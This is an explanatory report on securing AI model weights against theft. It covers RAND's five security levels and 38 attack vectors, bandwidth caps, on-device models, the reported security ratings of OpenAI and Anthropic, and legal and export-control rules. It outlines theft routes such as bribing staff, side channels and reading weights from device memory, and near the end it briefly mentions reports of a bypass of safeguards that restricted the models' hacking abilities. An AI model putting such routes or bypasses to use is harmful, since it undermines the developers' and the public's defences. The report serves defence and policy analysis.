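RAND's Security Level 4 calls for hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, that restricts all continuous output to around 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. The model's answers count towards the limit, so at roughly four bytes of text per token, the protected machines could send about 400 tokens a second to all their users combined, far too few for a popular chatbot. A developer could divide its users among many separately capped groups of machines, but an intruder who got into several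 groups could copy a different part of the model from each.

This drawback helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a laboratory that says it uses such caps. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights and can block suspicious transfers. The announcement does not include a figure for the limit. The controls are meant to slow a theft enough that the company would probably detect it before it was complete, even if the thief had already broken into much of its network. A cap for this purpose can be much looser than one meant to hold a thief back for decades, but it works only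 if someone notices the transfer.

The Ukrainian news site Babel, citing a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI protects its weights by letting nothing connect to the internet without specific approval, and that it keeps much of its technology on offline systems. Such a rule does not limit how much data can pass through an approved connection.

At Level 4, RAND recommends that developers ban phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines and remove the USB ports or seal them with glue, to keep insiders from copying the weights onto a drive.

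### Models on users' own devices

A phone or car that runs a model offline has to store both the encrypted weights and some means of decrypting them. Encryption still prevents a thief from getting the weights just by copying the file off a lost phone, and if the key never leaves the phone's security chip, the copied file is useless on another device. But the weights have to be readable while the model runs, and an owner who takes control of the operating system can search the memory for them. An isolated region makes the search harder, but it doesn't block side channels.

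A developer can't limit outbound traffic from a device it doesn't control. Anyone who extracts the weights from one device can post them online, which exposes the model used on every device. A developer that wants to keep its best model secret should therefore run it on its own servers and put a smaller one on the device, assuming that the smaller one may become public.

Integrity is easier to protect. The device can check the developer's signature whenever it loads the model and refuse to run an altered file. This protects the owner from tampering by others, although an owner with full control of the device can turn off the check.

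A closed model running in a customer's own data centre is better guarded than one on a phone, and fewer curious people have access to it. But the developer still has to trust the customer's staff, as the Mistral leak showed.

### RAND's five security levels

Each protection covers only some of the ways to steal a model. RAND identified 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that can help a thief reach the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

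| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Attacking the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in its encryption |
| Avoiding the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation or parameter extraction |
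| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Measuring a machine's emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Any one of these can be a weak point, so strong encryption does not protect the parameters from a bribed engineer who has permission to decrypt the file.

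The chance of success depends on the attacker. According to RAND, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are experts' rough judgements about an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. They are therefore not the odds of stealing a complete model from a leading laboratory.

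RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted access software, two independent layers of defence |
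| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware caps on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network or in special hardware, eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should still protect the parameters if every other layer fails. Higher security levels need more of these layers because state hackers often know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

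The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the levels as a guide, not a pass-or-fail standard for companies.

In 2024, RAND concluded that no one could yet reach SL5. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) states that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 data centers that only run finished models. The proposed data centers would use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. Their limited connections and fixed software would suit national security and emergency services but not most customers. The proposal recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim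 about SL5 still needs to be tested in a real building.

Reaching SL3 is a more immediate goal for most leading developers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, also published in August 2026, sets out 262 security controls, adapted from an existing NIST catalogue, against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND estimates that a developer can put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. They would protect the developer against organised crime and insiders, but not against the strongest state hackers.

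### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. RAND's levels are not a formal standard, so "just below" depends on the assessor's judgement.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they were "not even fully" at SL3. The article also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

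That admission is compatible with Anthropic's earlier announcement that it had activated its "ASL-3" protections. ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, but aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work.

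In response to the Financial Times report, Anthropic said that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required industry and government to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Proto Thema. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet.

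Further improvements would be expensive and could slow research. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect weights and partly to work on the model's behaviour. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It has set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own.

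Anthropic also used an AI-assisted search to find more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which it then fixed. The total does not show how many of these flaws would have helped a thief reach the weights.

If only one company pays for stronger security, it may fall behind its competitors, which is a reason for governments to set a common minimum. The Free Press Journal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

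### Legal duties to protect parameters

California's SB 53 covers both the confidentiality and the integrity of weights. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. The law also requires a report if someone dies or is injured because weights were accessed, altered or removed ("exfiltrated", in the law's terms) without authorisation.

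The injury condition leaves a large gap. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly for years, the developer might not have to report the theft under this provision, even though it would have to describe its defences in advance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 6, developers of the most capable models commit to protecting them against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

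These limits make sense if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, since an attacker has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. If open-weight models remain less than a year behind the best closed ones, many closed models will lose the code's protection within about a year. The duty to protect a model can therefore end while its parameters still hold sensitive text or users still need an unaltered copy.

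### Export controls on weights and on access

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or providing them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, points out that the order treated online access to a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that providing online access to software was not an export as long as the customer received no underlying code or technology.

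Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at nineteen days. One customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeds the government's legal powers.

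China's commerce ministry published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

The Chinese distinction depends on what the recipient gets. A company that installs a model on a foreign server sends its parameters abroad, where someone may copy them, while a foreign customer who uses a website receives only answers. The American order addressed a different danger. According to Mayer Brown's account, it followed reports of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept users from the models' full hacking abilities. A foreign user who bypassed them could have used the model to find and exploit software flaws without obtaining its parameters.
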